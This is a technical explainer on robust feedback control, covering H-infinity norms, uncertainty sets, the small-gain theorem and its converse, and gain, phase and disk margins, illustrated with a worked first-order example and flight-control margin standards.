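# H-infinity control and the structured singular value: guarantees under model mismatch, and why learned controllers rarely have them

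## Feedback loops and the gap between model and plant

Robust control is the branch of control theory that studies feedback controllers for machines known only approximately. An engineer designs a controller using a mathematical model that never matches the real machine exactly, and robust control provides proofs that the controller will still work on every machine within a stated distance of the model. H-infinity control is its best-known design method. The structured singular value is a number engineers use to test a finished design when several separate parts of the model may be wrong at once. The same mismatch occurs when engineers move a neural network controller from its training simulator to hardware, usually without any such proof.

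### The closed loop

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. It has an input u, which the controller sets, and an output y, which sensors measure. The controller compares y with a reference r, the desired value of y, and computes u from the difference. Since u affects y and y affects u, the plant and controller form a closed loop.

*Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) uses the Keck telescope in Hawaii as an example. The telescope's 10-metre mirror has 36 hexagonal segments. Three pistons push on the back of each segment, and sensors in the gaps measure how far neighbouring segments are out of line. The controller has to hold those displacements at precomputed values as the telescope turns under gravity, the night air changes temperature and the wind gusts. It has to do this even though no model of the segments, pistons and sensors can be perfectly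 precise.

Most of the theory concerns linear, time-invariant plants, in which doubling the input doubles the output and the same input produces the same response whenever it is applied. Doyle and colleagues defend this restriction because engineers build most systems to be as close to linear as they can, and a good controller keeps a system in its linear range. A differential equation with constant coefficients describes such a plant. The Laplace transform converts it into an algebraic equation by replacing differentiation with multiplication by a complex variable s. If the plant starts at rest, the transform of the output equals the transform of the input times the transfer function P(s), which is a ratio of two polynomials in s.

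A very small plant shows all of this. Let the output obey dy/dt = y + u. With s in place of the derivative, sy = y + u, so

P(s) = 1/(s − 1).

The poles are the values of s at which the denominator is zero, and a pole at p contributes a term e^(pt) to the response. This plant has one pole, at +1, so without control any small displacement grows like e^t and doubles about every 0.7 seconds. A linear system is stable when all its poles have negative real parts. Equivalently, every bounded input produces a bounded output, which is a property one could observe from outside the system.

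A controller that multiplies the error by a constant gain K = 3 sets u = 3(r − y). This is negative feedback, since a rise in y lowers u. Substituting gives dy/dt = y + 3r − 3y = −2y + 3r, so the closed loop has its pole at −2 and is stable. Scherer uses the same plant and gain in *Theory of Robust Control*, and notes that any constant gain above 1 stabilises the loop, because the pole is at 1 − K.

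Two transfer functions describe what the loop does. Write L = PK for the loop transfer function, here 3/(s − 1). The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) takes the reference to the error r − y, and the complementary sensitivity T = L/(1 + L) takes the reference to the output. In the example 1 + L = (s + 2)/(s − 1), so

S = (s − 1)/(s + 2) and T = 3/(s + 2).

S and T add up to 1, as they do in every loop of this form, so no controller can make both small at the same frequency. For a constant reference (s = 0), T(0) = 1.5, so the output settles at 1.5 times the value it should have. This controller tracks poorly, but it is simple enough that every calculation can be done by hand.

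A feedback loop can be unstable even when S and T are both stable. Hurák (2021), in *Intro to robustness and modeling uncertainty in dynamical systems*, gives the example of the plant (s − 1)/(s + 1) with the controller k(s + 1)/(s(s − 1)), where k is positive. The factor s − 1 cancels in the product, so L is k/s and both S and T are stable. But the transfer function from a disturbance at the output to the control signal still has a pole at +1, so the control signal grows without limit. Stability therefore has to mean that every signal in the loop stays bounded, which rules out cancelling an unstable pole in this way.

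### The H-infinity norm

Feed a sine wave of frequency ω into a stable linear system G and, once the transient has died away, a sine wave of the same frequency comes out. The complex number G(iω) gives the change: its magnitude is the factor by which the amplitude has grown or shrunk, and its angle is the shift in phase. As a function of ω, G(iω) is the frequency response. For a system with one input and one output, the H-infinity norm is the peak of its magnitude:

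‖G‖∞ = sup over ω of |G(iω)|.

In the running example, |T(iω)| = 3/√(ω² + 4), which is largest at ω = 0, so ‖T‖∞ = 1.5. The magnitude of S is √((ω² + 1)/(ω² + 4)), which rises from one half at ω = 0 and approaches 1 at high frequency but never reaches it, so ‖S‖∞ = 1. The plant P has no H-infinity norm, even though |P(iω)| has a peak of 1, because P is unstable and the norm is defined only for stable systems.

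The norm also has a meaning for signals that are not sine waves. Scherer defines the energy of a signal as the square root of the integral of its square over all time (physicists would leave out the root). The H-infinity norm is then the worst-case, or largest, ratio of output energy to input energy over all inputs of finite energy.

An H-infinity bound limits the ratio of error energy to reference energy. The ratio of their peaks is a different gain, which can be larger and which a user may also care about. In the running example, if the reference stays at −1 until the output settles at −1.5 and then switches to +1, the error at that instant is 2.5, although the reference never exceeded 1 in size and ‖S‖∞ is only 1.

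When a plant has several inputs and outputs, G(iω) is a matrix, and the amount by which it amplifies depends on how the input is spread across the channels. The largest singular value of a matrix, written σ_max, is the greatest factor by which it can stretch the length of a vector. The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, −1), which Hurák uses in his slides, has no entry above 2, but an input with equal parts in both channels comes out √10 ≈ 3.16 times as long. The general definition replaces magnitude by this number:

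‖G‖∞ = sup over ω of σ_max(G(iω)).

The energy interpretation carries over unchanged to vector signals. However, the length of a vector combines channels that may have different units, such as volts, metres and degrees. Hurák warns that the norm of such a model is uninformative until the engineer has rescaled the signals.

### How models go wrong

Doyle and colleagues distinguish two things that keep an engineer from predicting a plant's output: unknown inputs, such as wind and sensor noise, and unknown dynamics. A bounded disturbance affects the signals in a stable linear loop but cannot destabilise it. Robust stability concerns errors in the dynamics, because these change the loop's poles and can destabilise it.

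Hurák lists several sources of model error. Physical constants may be known only to within perhaps 5 per cent, or may drift with time. A linear model is accurate near one operating point, but the machine may run at another. The physics at high frequency may be poorly understood. Often the engineer knows a more accurate model but simplifies it on purpose to save modelling effort or computing time.

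A useful measure of all these errors is the relative error at each frequency, |P̃(iω)/P(iω) − 1|, where P is the nominal plant (the model used for design) and P̃ is the real plant. The table gives this error for five typical faults.

| Fault in the model | P̃/P − 1 | Size at 1 rad/s | Size at 10 rad/s | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain 20% higher | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pole of the running example at 2, not 1 | 1/(s − 2) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
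| Omitted delay of 0.1 s | e^(−0.1s) − 1 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Omitted actuator lag of 0.1 s | −0.1s/(0.1s + 1) | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Omitted bending mode | 1/(s² + 0.0396s + 1) − 1 | 25 | 1.01 | about 25 |

A wrong parameter may cause the largest error at low frequency, as the unstable pole does here. The delay and the lag matter mainly for fast signals. A delay shifts the phase of a sine wave without changing its amplitude, but when the shift reaches half a cycle, the real output has the opposite sign to the predicted one and the relative error is 200 per cent. The lag and the bending mode are unmodelled dynamics. They have their own internal state, which adjusting the nominal plant's coefficients cannot reproduce. The bending mode's numbers come from Scherer's model of a flexible satellite, which resonates near 1 rad/s with very little damping. A rigid-body model of that satellite would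 be wrong by a factor of about 25 at the resonant frequency.

Gain errors can also be larger than the accuracy figure on a data sheet. Hurák gives the example of a valve accurate to 1 per cent. On a step from 1 to 1.1 litres per minute, the change in flow may be off by 0.02 litres per minute, a fifth of the step.

### Errors as bounded perturbations

To prove anything, the engineer has to replace "the model is somewhat wrong" with a definite set of plants, called the uncertainty set. The simplest such set is a parameter interval. In the running example, one might know only that the plant is 1/(s − a) with a between 0 and 2. The interval is easy to interpret physically, but it covers only errors in the value of a and can't represent an unmodeled delay, for example.

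The additive form covers more cases by representing the real plant as P + Δ, where P is the model and the perturbation Δ is an unknown stable transfer function whose H-infinity norm is below a stated bound. At each frequency, the real response lies in a disk around P(iω). Because models are more accurate at some frequencies than at others, engineers usually write P + WΔ, where ‖Δ‖∞ < 1 and the weight W is a known transfer function whose magnitude sets the disk's radius at each frequency.

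In the multiplicative form the same idea applies to relative error:

P̃ = P(1 + WΔ), with ‖Δ‖∞ < 1.

Now |W(iω)| is the relative error allowed at frequency ω. A weight of 0.2 means up to 20 per cent everywhere. More often W is small at low frequency and passes 1 at high frequency, and beyond that point the disk contains zero, so that the model no longer fixes even the sign of the response. Hurák considers a plant whose gain, time constant and delay may each lie anywhere between 2 and 3, and covers all three with the single weight

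W(s) = (τs + r₀)/((τ/r∞)s + 1),

in which r₀ is the relative error for constant signals, r∞ the relative error at high frequency (often 2 or more, as the delay row of the table would suggest), and 1/τ roughly the frequency at which the error reaches 100 per cent. Engineers get such numbers from measurements or from a family of candidate models.

Covering a parameter this way has a price. Scherer lets the satellite's damping coefficient vary between half and twice its nominal value of 0.0396 and covers the result with W = 1.1s/(s + 0.5). The set now includes every plant produced by the damping and a great many that no value of the damping could produce, and the controller has to cope with them all. (He checks the cover on a plot. At the resonance itself the error approaches 1 while this weight is only 0.98, so the factor should be nearer 1.12.)

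Δ must be stable because a small difference in frequency response can hide an unstable mode. Adding 0.01/(s − 5) to the running example changes the frequency response by at most 0.002, which few experiments would detect, but it gives the closed loop a pole near +5 and makes it unstable. Scherer gives a somewhat wider definition that guards against the same problem. It requires the real plant to have as many unstable poles as the nominal one and the same poles on the imaginary axis, and its relative error must stay below |W(iω)|. Under this definition, 1/(s − 2) belongs to the set around 1/(s − 1) with weight 1.1/(s + 2), even though the pole has moved and the corresponding Δ is unstable.

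### The form of a guarantee

A robustness guarantee is a claim that one fixed controller stabilizes every plant in a given set. For example, the feedback gain K = 3 stabilizes every plant 1/(s − a) with a between 0 and 2, because the closed-loop pole is at a − 3, which lies between −3 and −1. A single unstable case in the set would make the guarantee false, however improbable that case is.

Testing sample plants cannot establish robust stability. Scherer simulates his satellite controller on sample plants from a set with uncertainty weight 0.8s/(s + 0.5), and the results suggest robust stability. An exact test then gives 1.09, above the limit of 1, so some plant in the set that he did not sample destabilises the loop. When the uncertainty Δ can be any stable transfer function below a given size, there is no finite list of coefficients to search, so the proof has to rely on the bound alone.

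The guarantee is also conditional on the physical machine belonging to the uncertainty set. Each member of these sets is a fixed linear system, so a parameter that drifts during operation requires a separate set. Doyle and colleagues acknowledge that moving from any model to the real system still takes a "leap of faith." With an explicit uncertainty set, the leap is smaller and the engineer can see where it occurs.

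According to Safonov and Fan's *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (1997), George Zames suggested in 1966 that coarse information about a system might be enough to judge its behaviour. The idea had little effect until the mid-1970s, when controllers that were optimal on paper gave disappointing results in design studies for a submarine and a fighter aircraft. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans applied Zames's methods to stability margins in 1976, Zames introduced H-infinity to control in 1981, and John Doyle named the structured singular value in 1982.

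## The small-gain theorem

The standard proof of stability from a bound on Δ alone goes back to *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966). When two stable systems are connected in a loop, so that each one's output feeds the other's input, the loop is stable if the product of their gains is below 1.

Gain here means the largest ratio of output energy to input energy, which for a stable linear system is the H-infinity norm. Let the systems G₁ and G₂ have gains g₁ and g₂, and let disturbances d₁ and d₂ enter at the two junctions. The inputs to the two systems are then

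e₁ = d₁ + G₂e₂ and e₂ = d₂ + G₁e₁.

The energy of a sum of signals is at most the sum of their energies, so

‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + g₂‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + g₂‖d₂‖ + g₁g₂‖e₁‖.

If g₁g₂ < 1, moving the last term to the left and dividing gives

‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖d₁‖ + g₂‖d₂‖)/(1 − g₁g₂),

and e₂ obeys a similar bound. Disturbances of finite energy therefore produce signals of finite energy everywhere in the loop.

This argument has a gap because subtracting g₁g₂‖e₁‖ from both sides is valid only if ‖e₁‖ is finite, which is what we are trying to prove. We can fix this by cutting off every signal at some finite time. Neither system responds to future inputs, so the same inequalities hold for the shortened signals, which have finite energy. The bound on the right doesn't depend on the cutoff time, so it also holds for the whole signal.

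The proof does not use linearity or time-invariance, so the theorem also applies to systems such as an amplifier whose gain varies over time but never exceeds g in magnitude. The energy gain of such an amplifier is at most g.

The drawback of this generality is that the theorem ignores phase, so its condition is sufficient but not necessary for the stability of a given pair of systems. Take G₁ = 10/(s + 1) and G₂ = −1. The product of the gains is 10, but the loop is stable, with its pole at −11. Changing G₂ to +1 moves the pole to +9 and makes the loop unstable. The gains are the same in both cases, so a test based only on gains can't distinguish the stable loop from the unstable one.

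### Redrawing the loop around Δ

The theorem does not apply directly to the running example, because the plant 1/(s − 1) is unstable and has no finite gain. Engineers get round this by grouping everything they know (the model P, the controller K and the weight W) into one system M, leaving only Δ outside it. M is stable because the controller stabilises the nominal plant.

For a multiplicative perturbation, set the reference to zero and let w = Δu be the output of Δ. The plant output is y = P(u + Ww) and the controller supplies u = −Ky. Eliminating y gives u = −L(u + Ww), and solving for u gives

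u = −WT w.

So M = −WT. The known part of the loop turns w into u, Δ turns u back into w, and these two systems make up the whole loop. For an additive perturbation, y = Pu + Ww, and the same steps give M = −WKS. With Δ no larger than 1 in H-infinity norm, the small-gain theorem yields two tests:

- additive uncertainty: ‖WKS‖∞ < 1
- multiplicative uncertainty: ‖WT‖∞ < 1

Wu's *Robust Control* gives two versions of the bound. The norm of M must be strictly below 1 if the set includes perturbations of size exactly 1, but it may equal 1 if every perturbation is strictly smaller than 1.

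If this small loop is stable, so is the whole perturbed system. Schuster (2023) points out in *Multivariable Robust Control* that every closed-loop transfer function of the perturbed system combines stable terms with the inverse of 1 − MΔ, so only that inverse can introduce instability. Schuster lists six ways of attaching Δ to a plant, which reduce to four when the plant has one input and one output. The table applies them to the running example (P = 1/(s − 1), K = 3) with W = 1.

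| Real plant | Test | Norm of M | Size of Δ tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| P + WΔ | ‖WKS‖∞ < 1 | 3 | below 1/3 |
| P(1 + WΔ) | ‖WT‖∞ < 1 | 1.5 | below 2/3 |
| P/(1 − WΔP) | ‖WPS‖∞ < 1 | 0.5 | below 2 |
| P/(1 − WΔ) | ‖WS‖∞ < 1 | 1 | below 1 |

The third form suits an uncertain pole. With W = 1 the real plant is 1/(s − 1 − Δ), so a constant Δ moves the pole to a = 1 + Δ. The test proves stability for every a between −1 and 3. The upper limit is exact because the closed-loop pole is at a − 3. Unlike the multiplicative set around an unstable model, this set includes plants that are stable without control.

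The multiplicative test requires |T(iω)| < 1/|W(iω)| at each frequency. Where the model may be wrong by 100 per cent, |T| must be below 1. For the satellite whose rigid-body model is wrong by a factor of about 25 at resonance, |T| must be below about 0.04 there. Since S + T = 1, S is then within 4 per cent of 1, and feedback has almost no effect on disturbances at that frequency.

Scherer reaches the same multiplicative test for his wider uncertainty set, in which Δ may be unstable. The gain inequality no longer applies, so he uses the Nyquist criterion, which counts how often the frequency response of L circles the point −1. For the actual plant 1/(s − 2) with weight 1.1/(s + 2), WT = 3.3/(s + 2)² has a peak of 0.825, so K = 3 still stabilises the plant. He warns that K = 3 does not stabilise the average of 1/(s − 1) and 1/(s − 2), which has two unstable poles and lies outside the set. The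 closed loop then has a pole at about +1.58, even though K = 3 stabilises both of the plants averaged.

### Why the test is also necessary

A loop formed by a single pair of systems can be stable even when the small-gain condition fails. But a robustness guarantee covers a whole set of systems, and when Δ may be any stable linear system of size below 1, the condition is necessary and sufficient. If ‖M‖∞ exceeds 1, one can construct a Δ in that set that destabilises the loop.

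Pick a frequency ω₀ at which σ, the largest singular value of M(iω₀), exceeds 1. The singular value decomposition supplies two vectors of length 1, v and q, such that M(iω₀) turns v into σq. These are the input that M amplifies most and the direction in which it comes out. Now define

Δ₀ = (1/σ) v q*,

where q* is the conjugate transpose of q. This matrix has size 1/σ, which is below 1, and it turns q into v/σ. M then turns v/σ back into q. A sine wave of frequency ω₀ in the direction q therefore goes round the loop and returns exactly as it started, so it persists with no input at all. In algebraic terms, I − MΔ₀ is singular.

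Schuster applies this construction to the matrix M with rows (2, 2) and (−1, −1), whose largest singular value is √10. The resulting Δ₀ has both rows equal to (0.2, −0.1) and size 1/√10 ≈ 0.316. (The slide prints the transpose, which does not make the loop singular.) Δ₀ maps the signal (2, −1) to (0.5, 0.5), and M maps that back to (2, −1).

The last step is to replace Δ₀, a complex matrix that applies only at the frequency ω₀, with a stable system Δ that has real coefficients and stays small at every frequency. If Δ₀ is real, Δ can be the constant Δ₀. Otherwise, Scherer uses all-pass filters of the form ±δ(s − c)/(s + c), with δ and c non-negative. Each filter scales the amplitude of every sine wave by δ and shifts its phase, and c and the sign can be chosen to give any desired phase shift at ω₀. When one such filter replaces each entry of v and of q*, the resulting product equals Δ₀ at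 ω₀ and has size 1/σ at all frequencies.

Scherer also notes an exception he considers largely overlooked. The construction always makes the M–Δ loop singular, but in rare cases the real closed loop stays stable because the redrawn loop includes more uncertainty than the real one. He gives rank conditions that rule this out and expects them to hold in most practical problems.

The construction depends on M turning sine waves into sine waves of the same frequency, so it doesn't carry over directly to a nonlinear M. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017) extends necessity to certain time-varying M, formed by placing a linear time-invariant system between two invertible linear systems of gain 1. In that result, Δ ranges over all systems of bounded gain. *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) contains a converse for a frequency-weighted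 small-gain theorem, again proved by constructing a destabilising component.

### The running example

Here T = 3/(s + 2) and ‖T‖∞ = 1.5, so the controller tolerates any stable relative error whose magnitude is below 1/1.5 = 2/3 at every frequency.

The peak of |T| is at ω = 0, where M = −1.5. The destabilising perturbation is the constant Δ = −2/3, which means the real plant has one third of the modelled gain. The plant then obeys dy/dt = y + u/3, and substituting u = −3y gives dy/dt = 0. The output stays wherever a disturbance leaves it, so the loop is at the edge of stability when |Δ| equals the small-gain bound of 2/3.

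The same test covers unmodelled dynamics. Suppose the actuator responds with a lag, so that the real plant is P/(τs + 1). The relative error is −τs/(τs + 1), and its product with T has magnitude

3τω / (√(τ²ω² + 1) · √(ω² + 4)).

To find the peak, square this expression and divide top and bottom by ω². The numerator becomes 9τ² and the denominator τ²ω² + 4/ω² + 1 + 4τ². The first two terms of the denominator have the constant product 4τ², so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at ω² = 2/τ. The denominator is then 4τ + 1 + 4τ² = (1 + 2τ)², and the peak is

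3τ/(1 + 2τ).

This is below 1 exactly when τ is below 1 second. A lag of 0.1 s gives 0.25, a lag of 0.5 s gives 0.75, and a lag of 2 s gives 1.2.

The true limit on τ comes from the closed-loop poles, which are the roots of (s − 1)(τs + 1) + 3 = τs² + (1 − τ)s + 2. Both have negative real parts exactly when τ < 1, which is the same limit the small-gain test gives. At τ = 1 the loop oscillates at √2 rad/s, which is also the frequency of the peak, and there the product of T and the relative error equals −1. The test is exact in this example because the lag happens to have the worst possible phase at that frequency.

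One calculation also covers a range of lags. The size of the error grows with τ at every frequency, so a weight that bounds the error for the longest expected lag bounds it for all shorter ones.

The small-gain test is almost as accurate for an omitted delay τ, whose relative error at frequency ω has magnitude 2|sin(ωτ/2)|. A numerical search shows that the test passes for delays up to about 0.42 s. The loop becomes unstable at about 0.435 s.

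Because the gain inequality holds for time-varying systems, the loop remains stable even if the plant's gain varies arbitrarily fast between, say, 0.4 and 1.6 times its modelled value. Checking the closed-loop pole for each fixed gain would not in general prove this.

### Why the test can be conservative

The small-gain test is conservative for gain increases. If the real gain is k times the modelled one, the closed-loop pole is at 1 − 3k, so the loop is stable for every k above 1/3 and responds faster as k grows. The test guarantees stability only up to k = 5/3.

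A bound on the size of Δ admits every phase, so a set that contains the error +2/3 also contains −2/3 and every other complex number of that size that a stable system can produce at some frequency. An error of +2/3 is harmless, but −2/3 brings the loop to the edge of instability. An engineer who wants to allow for a doubled gain (Δ = +1) has to enlarge the set until it also contains Δ = −1, a plant that doesn't respond to its input. No controller could stabilise the running example with its input disconnected, so the set correctly fails the test, even if the engineer knows that the gain can only rise.

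A different set can remove this loss. In the last row of the table, the real plant is P/(1 − Δ) with Δ below 1 in size, so a constant Δ multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − Δ), which can be any factor above one half. By the same theorem, any gain increase is now safe, but the guarantee no longer extends down to one third of the original gain. Disk margins, the subject of the next section, use this freedom to choose the shape of the set.

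The small-gain test is often more conservative when a system has several separate sources of error. Combining them into one full matrix Δ allows interactions between channels that may not exist in the real system. Schuster gives the example of a distillation column with an independent error in each of its two inputs. The controller is robustly stable against those errors, yet the single-matrix test fails over a wide range of frequencies. A test using the structured singular value correctly shows that the controller is robustly stable.

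## Gain, phase and disk margins

A stability margin is a number that tells an engineer how far a loop can change before it becomes unstable. To define one, multiply the loop transfer function L by a factor f, which equals 1 when the model is exact. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, derive all the common margins from a single condition on f. The closed-loop poles have negative real parts when f = 1, and they move continuously as f moves away from 1. A pole therefore has to reach the imaginary axis before the loop can become unstable, and there is a pole at iω exactly when

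1 + f L(iω) = 0.

Each kind of margin is the smallest change of one particular type that satisfies this equation at some frequency.

### Gain, phase and delay

For the gain margin, f is a positive real number g. The equation then holds only where L(iω) is real and negative, with g = 1/|L(iω)|. The upper limit of the margin is the smallest such g above 1, or infinity if there is none. The lower limit is the largest such g below 1, or zero if there is none. Engineers usually quote gains in decibels, 20 log₁₀ g, so 6 dB is about a factor of 2.

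Seiler and colleagues work through the loop

L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10).

At ω = √10 ≈ 3.16 rad/s the imaginary terms in the denominator cancel and leave −90. L is then −25/90, so the upper gain limit is 90/25 = 3.6. The lower limit is zero, because reducing the gain never destabilises this loop.

For the phase margin, f = e^(−iφ) has magnitude 1, so the equation can hold only where |L(iω)| = 1. The margin is the angle between L(iω) and −1 at that frequency. In the example, |L| = 1 at 1.78 rad/s and the phase margin is 29.1 degrees. The sign of φ doesn't matter, because taking the complex conjugate of the equation shows that a phase lead of the same size also destabilises the loop.

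A delay of τ seconds multiplies L(iω) by e^(−iωτ), which adds a phase lag of ωτ. The delay margin is therefore the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which |L| = 1. If there are several such frequencies, the smallest ratio counts. For the example, the delay margin is about 0.28 s. The same phase margin allows less delay in a faster loop. NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025), a set of workshop slides, includes a loop with a phase margin of 90 degrees at 1 rad/s, which tolerates 1.57 s of delay. At 10 rad/s, the same margin would tolerate only 0.157 s.

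### Required margins

Engineers usually ask for a gain margin of 6 dB in each direction and a phase margin of 45 degrees, figures that come from experience. The US Air Force specification MIL-F-9490D (1975) took its minimum margins for flight control systems from the range that earlier aircraft programmes had used successfully. At normal operating speeds, it required 6 dB and 45 degrees for oscillations between 0.06 Hz and the first aeroelastic mode, the lowest frequency at which airframe bending and air loads interact. It required only 4.5 dB and 30 degrees for slower oscillations, but 8 dB and 60 degrees for those above the first aeroelastic mode. The margins rise with frequency because high-frequency modelling errors are hard to find and correct in flight tests. A contractor could instead derive margins from the tolerances of the actual components, but they had to be at least half the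 standard values.

The US Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced that specification, but directs designers of new aircraft to the industry standard SAE-AS94900.

*Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), non-binding guidance for civil transport aircraft from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, recommends a gain margin of at least 6 dB and, separately, a phase margin of at least 60 degrees for structural modes. These margins apply to any single feedback loop at speeds up to the design dive speed. Above that speed, they may shrink linearly to zero at the edge of a larger envelope, 15 per cent faster. A manufacturer may use other criteria if it can justify them.

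A fixed phase margin requirement such as 45 degrees is adequate only if the loop's critical frequencies stay in the range where the model is accurate. Seiler and colleagues illustrate this with measurements from hard disk drives, which a later section describes.

### What separate margins miss

The military specification defined the gain margin at nominal phase and the phase margin at nominal gain. Real plants usually differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time.

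Seiler and colleagues give an extreme example in which L is a ratio of two seventh-degree polynomials. Its phase margin is 45 degrees, and the loop remains stable for gains between 0.2 and 2.1 times the nominal value, so it meets the usual requirements. But I calculate from the published coefficients that the curve of L(iω) comes within about 0.12 of −1 in the complex plane, near 2.35 rad/s. At that frequency, a 10 per cent rise in gain combined with just under 5 degrees of extra phase lag puts a pole on the imaginary axis. If the gain rises by 35 per cent, still far below the limit of 2.1 times nominal, a small fraction of a degree of extra lag is enough.

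The classical margins miss this because they depend on L only at isolated points. The phase margin uses the points where |L| = 1, but near 2.3 rad/s |L| peaks at about 0.99. The gain margin uses the points where L is real and negative, but near 2.38 rad/s the curve comes within 0.001 of the real axis without touching it.

An engineer tuning a simple controller by hand is unlikely to produce such a curve because, as Seiler and colleagues observe, controllers designed graphically did not have enough adjustable parameters. An automatic optimiser working with a richer class of controllers has many more. It can improve both margins, which depend on only a few points of the curve, while letting the curve approach −1 elsewhere, which makes the loop less robust to combined changes in gain and phase. The evidence is a single example, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

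### Disk margins

A disk margin allows f to be complex, so that gain and phase can change together. Seiler and colleagues define the set D(α, σ) as all factors of the form

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), with |δ| < α,

where δ is a complex number. Here σ is a real number called the skew and has no connection with singular values. For moderate α, these factors fill a disk in the complex plane that contains f = 1. The value of α sets the size of the disk, and σ sets whether it reaches further towards gain increases or gain decreases. With σ = 0, the gain can rise or fall by the same factor, which is a reasonable choice when little is known about the error. With σ = −1, f = 1 + δ, which is the multiplicative uncertainty of the previous section.

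The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in D(α, σ). To find it, substitute f into 1 + fL = 0 and multiply by the denominator:

(1 + L) + δ(½(1 − σ)L − ½(1 + σ)) = 0.

Dividing by 1 + L turns L into T and 1 into S inside the second bracket. Replacing T with 1 − S then gives

δ(S + (σ − 1)/2) = 1.

This is the condition for a pole on the imaginary axis in a loop made of δ and the stable system M = S + (σ − 1)/2. By the small-gain theorem, no δ smaller than 1/‖M‖∞ can destabilise that loop, and the construction in the previous section supplies one of exactly that size that does. So the disk margin is

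α_max = 1/‖S + (σ − 1)/2‖∞.

With σ = −1, the disk margin is 1/‖T‖∞, the same bound as in the multiplicative uncertainty test. With σ = 1, it is 1/‖S‖∞, the smallest distance from L(iω) to −1. With σ = 0, it is 2/‖S − T‖∞, which engineers call the symmetric disk margin.

To convert α to a guaranteed gain range, set δ = ±α. The ends of the range are

g_min = (2 − α(1 − σ))/(2 + α(1 + σ)) and g_max = (2 + α(1 − σ))/(2 − α(1 + σ)).

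The guaranteed phase range comes from the points where the edge of the disk crosses the unit circle:

cos φ = (1 + g_min g_max)/(g_min + g_max).

For σ = 0 these reduce to g_max = (2 + α)/(2 − α), g_min = 1/g_max and φ = 2 arctan(α/2). The table compares the classical margins of three loops with the guarantees from their symmetric disk margins.

| Loop | Classical gain range | Classical phase margin | Disk margin α | Guaranteed gain range | Guaranteed phase |
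|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) | 0 to 3.6 | 29.1° | 0.46 | 0.63 to 1.59 | 25.8° |
| Seventh-order loop | 0.2 to 2.1 | 45° | 0.13 | 0.88 to 1.14 | 7° |
| Running example | 1/3 to ∞ | 70.5° | 1 | 1/3 to 3 | 53.1° |

By phase margin, the seventh-order loop looks safer than the cubic one. By disk margin, it is much more fragile.

The guaranteed gain and phase ranges are never wider than the classical ones, but the guarantee also covers combined changes. It does not cover the full range of both at once, though. In an example from MathWorks' *Stability Analysis Using Disk Margins*, part of the documentation for the company's control software, the cubic loop's gain can vary by about 4 dB either way if the phase is exact, but by only about 3 dB if the phase may also be off by 17 degrees.

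The calculation also produces the perturbation that destabilises the loop. For the cubic loop it is f = 1.128 − 0.483i at 1.94 rad/s, which is a 23 per cent increase in gain with 23 degrees of lag. The filter

(0.627s + 3.226)/(s + 2.024)

has exactly this effect at 1.94 rad/s and stays on the edge of the disk at every other frequency. (Seiler and colleagues print 2.2024 in the denominator, which does not reproduce their value of f.) An engineer can insert the filter into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see how the failure would develop.

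Disk margins can also replace the customary requirements. A gain margin of 6 dB corresponds to α = 2/3 with σ = 0, which guarantees a phase margin of 37 degrees. NASA gives 6 dB and 37 degrees as a rule of thumb for changes at all plant inputs at once. (The slides give the threshold as α = 1/3, but their own formula yields 2/3 for these figures.) Guaranteeing 45 degrees requires α = 0.83, which raises the gain margin to 7.7 dB. When a user specifies separate gain and phase margins, the MathWorks tuning software enforces the smallest α that guarantees both. An optimiser under that constraint cannot produce the seventh-order loop, because the whole Nyquist curve has to stay outside a disk around −1.

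Because the disk margin is a minimum over frequency, engineers often plot its value at each frequency separately:

α(ω) = 1/|S(iω) + (σ − 1)/2|.

Engineers can plot the margins against frequency and compare them with the model error they expect at each frequency. Seiler and colleagues do this for a loop with a resonance near 10 rad/s. Its margins are weak in a wide band around the frequency where the loop gain |L| is 1, as expected, but also near the resonance.

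### The running example

As the previous section showed, the running example has its closed-loop pole at 1 − 3f, so its gain range is 1/3 to infinity. The magnitude of L(iω) = 3/(iω − 1) is 1 when ω² + 1 = 9, so at ω = √8 ≈ 2.83 rad/s. There

L = −1/3 − i√8/3,

so the cosine of the angle between L and −1 is 1/3. The phase margin is 70.5 degrees, or 1.231 radians, and the delay margin is 1.231/2.83 ≈ 0.435 s. This agrees with the delay at which the loop became unstable in the previous section.

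For the symmetric disk margin,

S − 1/2 = (s − 4)/(2(s + 2)).

Its magnitude is largest at ω = 0, where it equals 1, so α = 1. This guarantees stability for gain factors between 1/3 and 3, or for phase shifts of up to 53.1 degrees. A pure delay can destabilise the loop only at 2.83 rad/s, so the phase guarantee implies a delay margin of at least 0.33 s.

The lower gain limit is exact, but the phase guarantee is 17 degrees short of the true margin because it applies the smallest α at every frequency. That minimum occurs at ω = 0, where the destabilising factor is f = 1/3, a pure loss of gain. At 2.83 rad/s the loop tolerates α(ω) = √2, which converts to the true phase margin of 70.5 degrees.

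The choice of skew makes a large difference in this example.

| Skew σ | M | α | Guaranteed gain range | Guaranteed phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −T | 2/3 | 1/3 to 5/3 | 38.9° |
| 0 | S − 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 to 3 | 53.1° |
| 1/2 | S − 1/4 | 4/3 | 1/3 to ∞ | 70.5° |
| 1 | S | 1 | 1/2 to ∞ | 60° |

For σ = 1/2, M = ¾(s − 2)/(s + 2), whose magnitude is 3/4 at every frequency. The disk then becomes the half-plane where the real part of f exceeds 1/3. This half-plane contains exactly the constant factors for which the pole 1 − 3f has a negative real part, so it recovers both classical margins in full.

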